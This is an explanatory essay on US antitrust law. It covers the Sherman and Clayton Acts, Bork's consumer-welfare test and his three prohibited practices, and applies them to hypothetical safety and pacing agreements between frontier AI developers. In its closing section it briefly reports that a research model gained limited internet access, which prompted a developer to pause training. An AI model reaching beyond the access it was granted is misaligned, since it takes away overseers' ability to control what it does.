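# Bork's consumer-welfare test and his short list of prohibited practices, applied to agreements between AI developers

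## Antitrust law and the agreements AI developers make

Antitrust law is United States law that protects competition between businesses. Most other countries call it competition law. It forbids rivals from fixing prices, limits what a dominant company may do to keep others out, and lets the government stop some mergers. Congress wrote the main statutes in very general terms and left judges to work out what they prohibit, which has given legal scholars unusual influence over how the law is interpreted.

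Robert Bork, an influential Yale law professor and later a federal judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare, and that on this test it should prohibit only a short list of practices. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make or consider kinds of agreements that Bork did not have in mind, including agreements to test each other's models, warn each other of accidents, and even slow development together. The plaintiffs in a September 2026 class action treat an alleged agreement to slow AI development as a cartel.

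### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade." In 1911 the Supreme Court interpreted it to prohibit only unreasonable restraints, and that interpretation still governs. A literal reading would outlaw even partnerships, because two people who form one restrain trade in some sense, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out in its guide to the antitrust laws. The word "unreasonable" is not in the statute, and much of the case law since 1911 concerns what it means.

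Section 1 also applies only to agreements between two or more parties, so it does not cover a developer that decides alone to hold back a model for six months. If two developers promise each other to do this, a court can examine whether their agreement is reasonable.

Section 2 covers companies that act alone. It prohibits monopolizing a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so. The offence is getting or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Merely having a monopoly is legal, so a company that wins the whole market with a better product has not broken the law.

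Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly." Because of the word "may," the government can challenge a merger before it causes harm. Since 1976, companies have had to notify the government before a large merger. Section 7 is also relevant to agreements, because two developers that cannot lawfully coordinate might try to merge instead, and a single company cannot conspire with itself. The third statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act (also 1914), bans "unfair methods of competition." It covers everything the Sherman Act covers and somewhat more, but only the FTC can bring a case under it.

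### Who can sue

The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act. The maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who also faces up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the fine above $100 million, up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. Prosecutors typically bring criminal charges only for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing and bid rigging.

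For a company that signs a safety agreement in good faith, private suits are probably the bigger worry. Section 4 of the Clayton Act (*Suits by persons injured*, 2024) lets anyone injured "in his business or property" by an antitrust violation sue for three times the damages, plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. A cartel of developers that overcharged its customers by $200 million would owe them $600 million before costs and fees. Private plaintiffs can also obtain a court order against the practice. State attorneys general may sue on behalf of injured consumers in their states, as FindLaw's *Antitrust Enforcement and The Consumer* explains, and most states have their own antitrust laws. So even if the Justice Department decides to leave an agreement alone, a customer can still challenge it in court.

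The right to sue is limited to injuries to "business or property," which excludes bodily injury. In a case about bowling alleys, summarized in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, the Supreme Court added that plaintiffs seeking triple damages over an unlawful merger must prove an injury of the type the antitrust laws were meant to prevent. A customer who paid too much for a model has such an injury, but a bystander whom the model harmed in some other way generally does not.

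### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Judges have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, certain kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement exists, and the defendants may not argue that it did no harm or that they meant well. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and plain arrangements to divide up a market. In *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), the Supreme Court said that the restraints in this small group "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output."

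Everything else gets the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry into whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. It usually runs in three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof would be lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect proof would be market power together with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
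2. If the plaintiff manages that, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
3. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Supreme Court (2021) cited a count by a group of professors who had filed a brief in the case. They found that 809 of the 897 rule-of-reason cases that courts had decided since 1977 (90%) ended because the plaintiff failed to show a substantial anticompetitive effect. The count leaves out cases that settled, so it may overstate how often these suits fail, but the gap between the two rules is still so large that the choice between them very often decides the case.

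Judges do have an option in between, the "quick look," which the Supreme Court explained in *Alston* can be enough to approve or condemn a restraint at the extremes. Its example of quick approval comes from Bork, who as a judge in 1986 upheld the rules of a joint venture of moving companies largely because the venture had about 6% of the market. If it had cut its output, competitors with the other 94% would have taken over the business and the price would not have changed. Frontier developers acting together could hardly make that argument. For quick condemnation, the Court says judges should first have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue," and no court has much experience with AI safety agreements. Whether a joint pause counts as a new type of restraint or an old one under a new name could therefore have large financial consequences.

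### Horizontal and vertical agreements

A horizontal agreement is between competitors, such as two frontier developers. A vertical agreement is between firms at different stages of supply, such as a cloud provider and a developer that rents computers from it. Courts typically apply the per se rule only to horizontal agreements. They judge nearly every vertical agreement under the rule of reason, and the plaintiff has to define the market and show that the firm imposing the restraint has power in it, because a vertical restraint often poses no risk to competition without that power.

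*American Express* shows how this works in practice. The card company's contracts forbade shops to encourage customers to use cards with lower fees. The federal government and several states sued in October 2010 and won after a seven-week trial, having shown that the fees shops paid had gone up. They lost on appeal, and in June 2018 they lost again in the Supreme Court, by five votes to four. The majority held that a card network sells one product, the transaction, to a shop and a cardholder together, so higher fees for shops were not enough to prove harm to competition. The plaintiffs needed to show that transactions as a whole cost more than they would in a competitive market, that there were fewer of them, or that competition had suffered in some other way. The case failed at this first step because they had shown none of these, and the number of credit-card transactions had grown by 30%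 between 2008 and 2013.

Courts do not apply the per se rule to every horizontal agreement. In *Alston*, about 1,100 colleges had agreed, through their athletic association, to cap what they gave student athletes. The association did not contest that this was price fixing among competitors in a market it controlled. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, and the athletes won. The trial judge had struck down the caps on education-related benefits, such as tutoring and graduate scholarships, and left the other limits in place. A court could likewise uphold some clauses of an agreement between AI developers and strike down others.

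### Why rival developers might want to agree

Companies that compete hard may still want to agree about safety, because each fears falling behind if it alone takes the time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early and full statement of this argument, and builds on a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first pays better than coming second. Testing uses time and money that could go into speed. If one company trims its testing, it moves ahead of others in the expected order, which gives them a reason to trim theirs too. Once all of them have done so, their order is roughly what it was before, but their products are riskier. Each company would have preferred that everyone stay careful, but none could bring that about on its own.

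Askell and colleagues put the choice as a game between two companies. Let *a* be what a company expects to gain if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. Let *p* be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other will be careful. Being careful is then rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With made-up payoffs of *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so no amount of trust makes care the better choice. If the companies sign a contract with a penalty for cheating that lowers *c* to 2, the right side falls to *p* + 1, and care is the better choice once *p* is above one half. A binding agreement can therefore make care worthwhile when goodwill alone can't, and section 1 is meant to police binding agreements between competitors.

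Askell and colleagues assume that coming first is valuable, but concede that it may not be. A company that follows can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. The race on safety also has the same structure as a price war, in which every seller would be better off if all kept prices up, yet each cuts them. Antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to keep prices up, since buyers gain when they compete. Askell and colleagues reply that low prices help customers, while an unsafe AI system can hurt people who never bought it. They add that companies could stop competing over how little to spend on safety and still compete in research. They may be right, but a promise to spend some minimum on testing is still a promise not to compete in one respect, and if the testing takes months, it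 begins to resemble a promise to delay release.

Fear of antitrust liability may already hold developers back from collaborating on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that worry about regulators may have been the reason. That is a guess about motive, and Anthropic's request for clearer rules on how AI companies may work together on safety standards is better evidence.

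### Eight sample agreements

An earlier and longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), lists possible forms of direct cooperation between developers, including joint testing, incident sharing and pauses. Some of the eight simplified agreements below are based on that list, and several others are ones that no safety advocate would propose.

1. A joint evaluation suite. Competing developers write one set of tests for dangerous behaviour and run it on each other's models. Each remains free to release what it likes, whatever the results.
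2. Shared incident reports. Developers promptly tell each other about safety failures and near misses, including some that involve unreleased models.
3. A pause triggered by a failed evaluation. A developer whose model fails an agreed safety test notifies the others, and all of them stop work on models of that type until adequate safeguards exist.
4. An agreed ceiling on capability. Developers promise not to train or release any model above a fixed level of ability, whether or not any model has failed a safety test.
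5. An exclusive cloud or model-access deal. A cloud provider reserves scarce computing capacity for one developer, or a developer offers its model through one cloud provider only.
6. A shared outside auditor. Several developers agree to hire the same independent firm to inspect their models before release. The auditor sees confidential material from all of them.
7. A secret agreement to drop a safeguard. Two developers find that a check against dangerous requests costs money and annoys customers, and they privately agree that both will remove it.
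8. A joint refusal to supply a rival. Developers that sell access to their models agree that none of them will sell to a particular competitor, and they give its poor safety record as the reason.

The pause and the ceiling are pacing agreements, meaning agreements to slow, pause or cap the development or release of more capable models. The exclusive deal is vertical. The shared auditor is harder to classify because each developer's contract with the auditor is vertical, but the developers' understanding that they will all use the same one is horizontal. The other agreements are horizontal.

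A reader can mostly work out from Bork's book which of the eight agreements his rule would ban. Deciding whether those are the right ones to ban also requires a view of how each agreement affects people who have no dealings with the developers.

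## What Bork meant by consumer welfare

Bork judged a business practice by whether it leaves buyers and sellers, taken together, richer or poorer. He set out this test in *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966), which argues that Congress wanted the courts to pursue only consumer welfare. He defined consumer welfare as "the maximization of wealth or consumer want satisfaction." Judges would have to separate agreements that increase wealth through efficiency from those that reduce it by restricting output.

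*The Antitrust Paradox* divides efficiency into two parts. Allocative efficiency concerns what an economy produces and is highest when labour, machines and materials go to the uses that buyers value most. Productive efficiency concerns how well companies use those resources. A company improves it by making the same product at lower cost or a more valuable product at the same cost. A cartel that cuts output harms allocative efficiency, because some people go without a product they would have paid more for than it costs to make. A merger that lets two companies share one plant may improve productive efficiency. Consumer welfare depends on the net effect of the two. *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox* (Orbach 2010) quotes the book's statement that the task of antitrust is "to improve allocative efficiency without impairing productive efficiency so greatly" that consumer welfare falls or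 fails to rise.

The book also calls consumer welfare "merely another term for the wealth of the nation," and the nation includes the owners of companies. When a monopoly raises its price, the customers who keep buying pay more, and the owners receive exactly what those customers lose. *The Tempting of Antitrust* (Crane, 2014) quotes Bork's description of this as "merely a shift in income between two classes of consumers," since owners buy things too. Bork therefore left the transfer out and counted only the combined gain or loss of buyers and sellers, which economists call total surplus. Taken literally, a nation's wealth would also cover people who neither make nor buy the product, but *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (Hovenkamp, 2019) observes that Bork paid little attention to them.

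### A worked example

Suppose demand for a product is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units people buy at that price. Each unit costs 40 to make. Competition pushes the price down to 40, which just covers sellers' costs, and people buy 60 units. The most eager buyer would have paid almost 100 and the last one only 40, so consumer surplus is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800.

If the sellers form a cartel, they will choose the output that maximizes (*P* − 40) × *Q*, which is 30 units at a price of 70. Consumer surplus falls to ½ × 30 × 30 = 450, and the sellers make 30 × 30 = 900. Buyers lose 1,350, but 900 of that goes to the sellers, so Bork would count only the other 450 as a loss. Nobody receives that 450, which economists call the deadweight loss.

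Now suppose the sellers combine their operations, which cuts the unit cost to 20. With no competitors left, they sell 40 units at a price of 60.

| | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, unit cost 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Cartel, unit cost 40 | 70 | 30 | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Combination, unit cost 20 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

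The cartel fails whether a court looks at total surplus or consumer surplus. Compared with competition, the combination raises total surplus by 600 but lowers consumer surplus by 1,000, so a court would approve it on the first measure and condemn it on the second.

The economist Oliver Williamson set out this trade-off in 1968. His method compares the deadweight loss from the lost sales, here ½ × 20 × 20 = 200, with the saving on the units that the sellers still make, here 20 × 40 = 800. Williamson found that, with typical demand, a 4% cut in costs could make up for a 20% rise in price. In the example, total surplus rises if the unit cost falls below about 30.7. No saving, however large, would satisfy the consumer surplus test, because the combination would charge 50 even if production became free.

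Hovenkamp objects that Williamson assumed perfect competition before the merger, which is rare in markets where mergers are disputed. The same demand curve shows how much this matters. If the price rises from 40 to 50, buyers take ten fewer units and total surplus falls by 50. A saving of 1 on each of the remaining 50 units offsets that loss. If the price instead rises from 55 to 65, buyers again take ten fewer units, but the sellers had also been earning a profit of 15 on each of those units. The loss is now 200, and offsetting it requires a saving of about 5.7 on each of the remaining 35 units. Frontier developers are few and have large fixed costs to recover, so their market probably looks more like the second case.

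Bork would not have let a judge make these calculations. He called the problem of measuring productive efficiency in a particular case "utterly insoluble," and preferred to sort practices by type. He would ban agreements that only remove competition and presume that most others are efficient. His rules can therefore give a different result from his test. The merger in the example easily passes the test, but it creates a monopoly, and mergers to monopoly are one of the few kinds he would have stopped.

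### What Congress intended

Bork argued first that courts should pursue only consumer welfare because Congress had told them to. Senator John Sherman's original bill condemned arrangements that tended to prevent full and free competition or to "advance the cost to the consumer." Bork also inferred this goal from the rules that Congress expected the courts to apply. A flat ban on cartels does not let a judge spare one because it keeps small firms alive or gives their owners a shorter working day. Congress was willing to allow a monopoly that a company won by efficiency alone, although such a monopoly ruins small rivals as surely as any other. The members who wanted special treatment for farm and labour organizations mostly proposed to exempt them, and none suggested that judges should balance farmers' interests against consumers'. Bork accepted that many legislators cared about small businesses,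 but he thought they meant this concern to give way whenever it conflicted with consumer welfare.

Robert Lande, a law professor, studied the same debates and concluded that Congress mainly wanted to stop the trusts, the large business combinations of the time, from taking wealth from consumers. Several legislators believed the trusts were more efficient than smaller companies, but Congress still legislated against them. In Lande's view, consumers have a right to buy at a competitive price, and a monopolist takes that right from them without compensation.

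Sherman's words support Lande. He answered the argument that combinations lower their costs by saying that "this saving of cost goes to the pockets of the producer." He was describing the kind of combination in the worked example, 78 years before Williamson, and he gave this as a reason to pass the law. Orbach points out that Bork remarked in a footnote that Sherman was "not necessarily correct." Sherman may have been wrong about the economics, but that does not change what he intended. Much of Bork's evidence shows legislators worrying about high prices, which supports a consumer surplus test at least as well as a total surplus test.

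Other scholars doubt that consumers were Congress's main concern. In 1989 Hovenkamp argued that Congress chiefly wanted to protect small producers from more efficient rivals, and Grandy (1993), in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act*, concluded that a consumer-welfare standard did not survive the legislative process. Crane partly defends Bork by noting that only two of the twenty pages in his book's chapter on congressional intent deal with the Sherman Act's legislative history. The chapter relies more on the wording of the statutes, how they fit together, and what courts can sensibly do. Crane's account is fair, but it means that the case for a single goal depends heavily on Bork's claims about judges.

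### What judges are competent to weigh

Bork's main target among judges was Learned Hand, who wrote in the 1945 *Alcoa* case that one purpose of the antitrust laws was to preserve an economy of small units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost." Hand did not explain how much cost was acceptable, or how a court should tell when small units matter more than low prices. Bork thought that only a legislature could properly make that choice. If Congress has not said how to weigh other values against efficiency, he thought, judges should decide cases on efficiency alone.

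Orbach objects that antitrust courts can measure surplus but not welfare. Consumer surplus depends on what people are willing to pay in one market, which may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Cheaper cigarettes increase consumer surplus even though they make smokers sicker. In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case about a cigarette price war, the Supreme Court described failed attempts at predatory pricing as generally "a boon to consumers." The same problem could arise with an AI model if customers pay more for it than they would if they could see its faults. Bork partly anticipated this objection, writing that his standard had no "sumptuary or ethical component" and left it to consumers to define what they regard as wealth. But a judge who accepts their definition still accepts a view about what counts as a benefit.

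Total surplus also reflects such a view, since it gives a dollar the same weight whoever holds it. Farrell and Katz (2006), in *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust*, acknowledge this but still defend total surplus as the ultimate aim of antitrust, because other policies are better suited to redistributing income. Orbach also concludes that antitrust law would work better if it maximized total surplus, though he mainly wants courts to stop calling total surplus "consumer welfare".

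### Predictable rules

A single standard should also let companies work out in advance what they may do. In *An Introduction to Bork (1966)*, Ginsburg (2006), a federal appeals judge, credits Bork with making antitrust decisions less arbitrary and more predictable. Even Grandy, who rejects Bork's historical account, agrees that Bork's thesis gives courts "a clear and cogent set of rules" and that no rival view does this as well.

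Hovenkamp thinks this is an argument for a different test. To apply total surplus properly, a court needs to know the size of the cost saving, the number of units it covers, the price increase and the shape of the demand curve. Hovenkamp knew of no American court that had ever based a judgment on the full calculation. He would ask only whether a practice lowers output or raises price, so a court would need to know the direction of the change but not its size. By his account, Bork made total surplus look workable by accepting claims of efficiency without proof and doubting nearly every theory of harm except price fixing. Someone who applied total surplus but demanded proof of efficiencies would ban far more than Bork did.

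This seems to me the most serious of the objections, because it applies whichever surplus one prefers. -->

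## The three practices Bork would prohibit

Near the end of *The Antitrust Paradox*, Bork listed the only practices he thought the law should prohibit. Balto, in *What If Judge Bork Had Become Justice Bork?*, quotes his wording for each, and Brietzke (1979), in *Robert Bork, The Antitrust Paradox*, a hostile review of the book, adds the limits Bork put on them:

1. "The suppression of competition by horizontal agreement." Rivals may not agree to fix prices or divide markets, unless the agreement is ancillary to some legitimate joint business.
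2. "Horizontal mergers creating very large market shares." Bork meant mergers that leave fewer than three significant rivals.
3. "Deliberate predation." This is conduct designed to drive out rivals, keep new ones from entering or discipline existing ones. Vigorous competition does not count, even if it ruins a rival.

Bork held much of this view by 1965, when he and Ward Bowman, another Yale law professor, published the essay *The Crisis in Antitrust*. According to *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement* (2025), they approved of the rule against naked price fixing but thought courts were punishing exclusionary practices that were mostly imaginary. Bork still thought so in 1978. *Afterword*, an essay on his antitrust legacy, quotes his judgment that enforcement against exclusion had "proved more harmful to the integrity and rationality of antitrust" than enforcement against collusion.

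Posner, a fellow member of the Chicago school (the lawyers and economists who rebuilt antitrust on basic price theory), drew a shorter list from the school's early work, with only cartels and very large horizontal mergers. Bork also included predation, though he meant something unusual by it.

### Predation by other means than price

Summaries of Bork often give the third prohibition as predatory pricing, selling at a loss until rivals leave and then raising the price. Bork thought this hardly ever happened. *Monopolistic Competition, Second Best, and The Antitrust Paradox* (Markovits, 1979) summarizes his argument that predatory pricing would rarely be profitable. *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* (Giocoli, 2022) recounts that Bork and Bowman had already described price predation in 1965 as ordinary competitive behaviour that courts had mislabelled.

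Bork worried more about companies that use the government against their rivals. Brietzke's examples from the book's chapter on this include sham lawsuits, sharp lobbying and pressure on local zoning boards. A large company that cuts its price loses money on every sale, but a baseless lawsuit may cost it no more than it costs the small company it sues, and the delay alone may be worth the expense.

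Bork also accepted that a private refusal to deal could be predatory. He thought the Supreme Court was right in *Lorain Journal* (1951) to condemn a newspaper that turned away advertisers who also bought time on a new local radio station. The restraint was vertical because the newspaper imposed it on its own customers. Bork otherwise wanted to leave vertical restraints alone, but he made an exception for deliberate attempts to destroy a rival.

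### How large a merger

Bork guessed that the law should permit mergers that create a company with up to 60% or 70% of a market. He settled on a stricter rule partly as a "tactical concession to the current oligopoly phobia" (quoted in Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2014, *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?*). Under this rule, a horizontal merger is presumptively lawful if other companies in the industry could make mergers of similar size and still leave three significant companies.

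Adams's *Should Merger Policy Be Changed?* gives the market shares that Bork derived from this. In a market of many small companies, a merger could create a company with up to about 40% of the market. If one company already had 50%, it could not merge with any competitor, and no other merger could create a company with more than 30%. Both limits seem to come from leaving 20% for a third company.

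Ashenfelter and colleagues read the rule as a ban on mergers that take a market from three companies to two, with those from four to three allowed. This is right for some markets but not all. If four developers each had 25%, a merger between two of them would create a company with 50%. A matching merger between the other two would leave only two companies, so Bork's formula would count against the first merger. In a market with a few leaders of similar size, his rule is somewhat stricter than it is reputed to be.

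### Naked and ancillary restraints

Most of the eight sample agreements are horizontal and none is a merger, so whether Bork's rule would prohibit them depends mainly on what counts as "ancillary." The term comes from *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel*, which William Howard Taft decided in 1898 as a federal appeals judge.

Six makers of cast-iron pipe had agreed not to compete for contracts, many of which were with cities. They reserved certain cities for particular members, and the other members put in higher bids there for show. For many other jobs they held a private auction. The company that offered to pay the most into a common pool won the right to the job, and the rest again bid high. In court they argued that their prices had been reasonable.

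Taft refused to consider whether the prices were fair. Judges who had tried to decide how much restraint of competition was good for the public had, he wrote, "set sail on a sea of doubt." He looked instead at the purpose of the restraint. Courts had long enforced some promises not to compete, such as a promise by the seller of a bakery not to open another one across the street. Without that promise, the old customers might follow the seller, and nobody would pay much for the business. The promise is valid if it goes no further than the sale requires. The pipe makers had agreed only not to compete, without selling a business or running one together, so their restraint was naked, and evidence of fair prices could not justify it.

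Judges made little use of Taft's distinction for much of the twentieth century. Bork revived it and gave it an economic basis in *The Rule of Reason and the Per Se Concept*, published in two parts in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1965 and 1966. Partners in a law firm agree on fees, divide up fields of work and promise not to take clients on the side. These agreements could be described as price fixing and market division, but they also help the partners combine their work. Bork argued that companies that combine only part of their business by contract should be treated like these partners. When two companies sell under a shared brand, for example, neither will spend much on local advertising if the other can collect the resulting sales. An agreement to stay out of each other's territory may therefore lead both to advertise more.

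### *Rothery Storage v. Atlas Van Lines*

Bork applied the test himself in *Rothery* (1986), a moving-company case that the Supreme Court later cited in *Alston*. Atlas moved household goods nationwide through independent local companies that acted as its agents. After Congress deregulated the industry around 1980, agents could more easily take on long-distance moves for themselves, and some did so using Atlas's equipment, training and reputation. In 1982 Atlas announced that it would drop agents who kept doing this unless they moved that work into a separate company with a different name. Rothery and several other movers sued, calling the policy a boycott by competitors because agents sat on Atlas's board.

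Bork accepted that the policy was partly horizontal and that it removed some competition. He upheld it because Atlas and its agents together ran a national moving service, and the policy made that service work better. An agent that used Atlas's reputation and equipment for its own jobs did so at Atlas's expense, and Atlas would have had less reason to keep paying for them. The policy was also no broader than necessary, because agents could still compete through separate companies.

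With only about 6% of the market, Atlas could not raise prices by doing less business, so Bork reasoned that it must have adopted the policy to improve efficiency. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the same court, joined his opinion. The third judge, Patricia Wald, agreed with the result but did not want courts to decide such cases on a small market share alone. She preferred a fuller, less tidy inquiry until the Supreme Court said that efficiency was the only goal of antitrust law.

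Bork also remarked that the Supreme Court had effectively overruled its decisions in *Sealy* (1967) and *Topco* (1972), which had condemned joint ventures for dividing territory among their members. Balto reports that critics saw this as a sign that Bork was willing to rewrite the law. The remark was at least premature, because in 1990 the Court relied on *Topco* to condemn an agreement between two companies that sold bar exam courses. One had agreed to stay out of Georgia and the other to stay out of the rest of the country, and the price of the course in Georgia had risen from $150 to over $400.

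### The rule as a series of questions

Bork did not write his rule as a checklist, but a reader can put it together from the book, the Yale articles and *Rothery*. For any agreement, ask:

1. Does it combine the companies? If so, apply the merger rule.
2. Is it a deliberate attempt to drive out, delay or discipline a rival by means other than serving customers better? If so, it is illegal, whether it is horizontal or vertical.
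3. Are the parties competitors, or likely to become competitors? If not, it is lawful.
4. Does it limit competition between them? If not, it is lawful.
5. Are they also producing something together? If not, the limit is naked and therefore illegal.
6. Does the limit help the joint activity work, and is it no broader than necessary? Any part that goes further is illegal.
7. Is their combined market share too small for them to restrict output, and is there no sign that this was their main purpose? If both are true, the agreement is lawful.

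The secret agreement to drop a safeguard fails at the fifth question, because the two developers do nothing together except agree. In a harder case, two developers set up a joint laboratory to test models and promise not to hire each other's staff. If the promise covers only the people they send to the laboratory, and only while they work there, it probably passes the sixth question, because without it each developer would hesitate to send its best testers. A promise that covers every engineer at both companies does little for the laboratory and holds down pay, so a judge should strike down the promise but could allow the laboratory to continue.

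The last question causes the most trouble for frontier developers. Several of them acting together will usually have a large combined share, so even an ancillary restraint may give them the power to restrict output. Such an agreement is not a naked restraint, but Bork's rule does not make it lawful either. A judge would have to weigh the efficiency against the lost output, a calculation Bork thought no court could make.

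### What Bork would leave alone

Bork wanted the law to stop interfering with nearly everything else, because he thought companies adopt these practices to lower their costs or sell more. Balto's list of what he would have left alone includes:

- small horizontal mergers
- all vertical mergers, and all conglomerate mergers (those between companies in unrelated markets)
- limits that a manufacturer puts on its dealers' prices or territories
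- tying, where a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another
- exclusive dealing, and requirements contracts, in which a customer agrees to buy all it needs of a product from one seller
- price discrimination, or charging customers different prices for the same thing

Bork wanted judges to dismiss challenges to these practices without studying their effects. Under this rule, the exclusive cloud deal among the sample agreements would be lawful unless someone could show it was predatory.

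American courts have moved a long way towards this list since the 1970s, but they have mostly stopped at the rule of reason.

| Practice | Bork | US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Naked price fixing or market division | Illegal | Illegal per se |
| Ancillary limits between competitors | Lawful if the parties' share is small | Rule of reason |
| A manufacturer's limits on its dealers | Lawful | Rule of reason |
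| Exclusive dealing | Lawful unless predatory | Rule of reason |
| Tying | Lawful | Often illegal if the seller has market power in the first product |
| Predatory pricing | No rule against it | Illegal if the price is below cost and the seller is likely to recover its losses later |
| Sham lawsuits against a rival | Illegal | Illegal only if the suit is objectively baseless |

The law on dealers began to change with *Sylvania* (1977), when the Supreme Court stopped treating limits on where a dealer may sell as illegal per se. It did the same for minimum resale prices in *Leegin* (2007). These decisions gave the Chicago school much of the substance it wanted, but they left courts to judge each restraint by its effects under the rule of reason. *The Chicago School and the Formal Rule of Law* (Stones 2018) shows that Bork and other leading members consistently opposed this case-by-case approach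 and wanted courts to build the economics into fixed rules. In practice the difference may be modest, since plaintiffs rarely get past the first step of the rule of reason. But a company with a lawful agreement may still have to pay for years of litigation before a court upholds it.

In 1993 the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. Balto suggests that Bork would have argued for a broader rule, and might have found a violation in that case, if the Senate had confirmed him to the Court in 1987.

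### Mergers today

Merger law was very strict when Bork wrote. In 1966 the Supreme Court broke up a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of sales. The government's 1968 guidelines said that in a highly concentrated market it would ordinarily challenge a merger of two companies with 4% each. Ashenfelter and colleagues agree with Bork that merger law was too strict, and credit him with much of the improvement since. But they conclude from later studies of completed mergers that his proposal was too permissive. Mergers in markets with only a few sellers can raise prices even when they create neither a monopoly nor a dominant company.

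Courts never adopted his threshold. *Horizontal Mergers* describes the presumption they still use, from *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), that a merger is probably harmful if it gives one company an undue share of the market and makes the market significantly more concentrated. Hovenkamp and Shapiro note that Bork largely denied any link between the number of companies and how well a market performs, as long as there are at least two. On that view, requiring a third company was a concession, as Bork said it was.

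The merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in December 2023 set numerical thresholds for the presumption. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this total by more than 100 points and either brings it above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market. Companies can try to rebut the presumption. In February 2025, the FTC's new leadership kept the guidelines in force.

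Suppose five developers have 20% each, for a total of 2,000. If two merge, the new company has 40% and the total rises by 800 to 2,800. The merger fails both versions of the agencies' test. Bork would have presumed it lawful, because even if two of the other developers also merged, three companies would remain, with 40%, 40% and 20%.

The guidelines also cover vertical mergers, such as those that let a company limit its rivals' access to something they need. Bork would never have stopped a merger for that reason. Balto wrote in about 2005 that enforcers from both parties had stopped citing *Brown Shoe* (1962), a merger decision that Bork detested for protecting small shops. The 2023 guidelines cite it repeatedly, so Bork's victory looks less complete than it did then.

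### Is the list too simple?

The law professor Christopher Leslie thinks Bork persuaded judges mainly because his account of antitrust was easy to follow. Leslie argues in *Antitrust Made (Too) Simple* that Bork made his own list look like common sense by exaggerating how strict the old law was. Bork wrote that vertical mergers were "all but completely illegal," but Leslie cites a count in which the government challenged only 27 between 1960 and 1970 and two purely vertical ones in the 1970s. Bork also wrote as if courts nearly always condemned requirements contracts, although the Supreme Court had said in 1961 that they were not illegal per se.

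These corrections to Bork's account of the old law are fair, but they don't show that his list is wrong. Brietzke's objection is more relevant to the list. Businesses have invented many ways of restricting competition, and in Brietzke's view judges developed complicated doctrines in response, at considerable expense. If courts dropped the doctrines, businesses could return to the practices. Markovits agrees with Bork that vertical agreements often make companies more efficient, but disputes his claim that only a company with a very high share of a concentrated market can reduce competition. Where products differ, two companies may be each other's closest competitors for particular customers even if neither has a large share of the whole market.

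The list is also harder to apply than it looks, because a judge has to interpret the words "ancillary," "significant" and "deliberate." The judge must decide whether a joint activity is real, which smaller companies count as significant rivals, and whether a company that hurt a competitor meant to.

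## Agreements to slow or limit AI development

An agreement between AI developers to slow or limit development is horizontal and is not a merger, so it falls under the first item on Bork's list, the suppression of competition by horizontal agreement. A judge applying that item would have to decide whether the developers agreed, whether slower development counts as a restriction of output, and whether the limit is naked or ancillary to something the developers do together. The answers depend on details that are usually missing from public arguments about a "pause".

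### Agreement and parallel conduct

Rivals can all slow down without breaking the law if each decides independently. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). If Anthropic had read about this and stopped too, that would have been parallel conduct, which is lawful even when companies watch each other closely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would have applied if the two had promised each other to stop.

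Courts seldom have direct evidence of an agreement, so they usually have to infer one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the regional telephone companies, which had stayed out of each other's territories after Congress opened local markets to competition. The customers cited one chief executive's public remark that moving into a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court still held that the complaint was inadequate, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Plaintiffs must now state facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible, before they can demand the defendants' internal documents.

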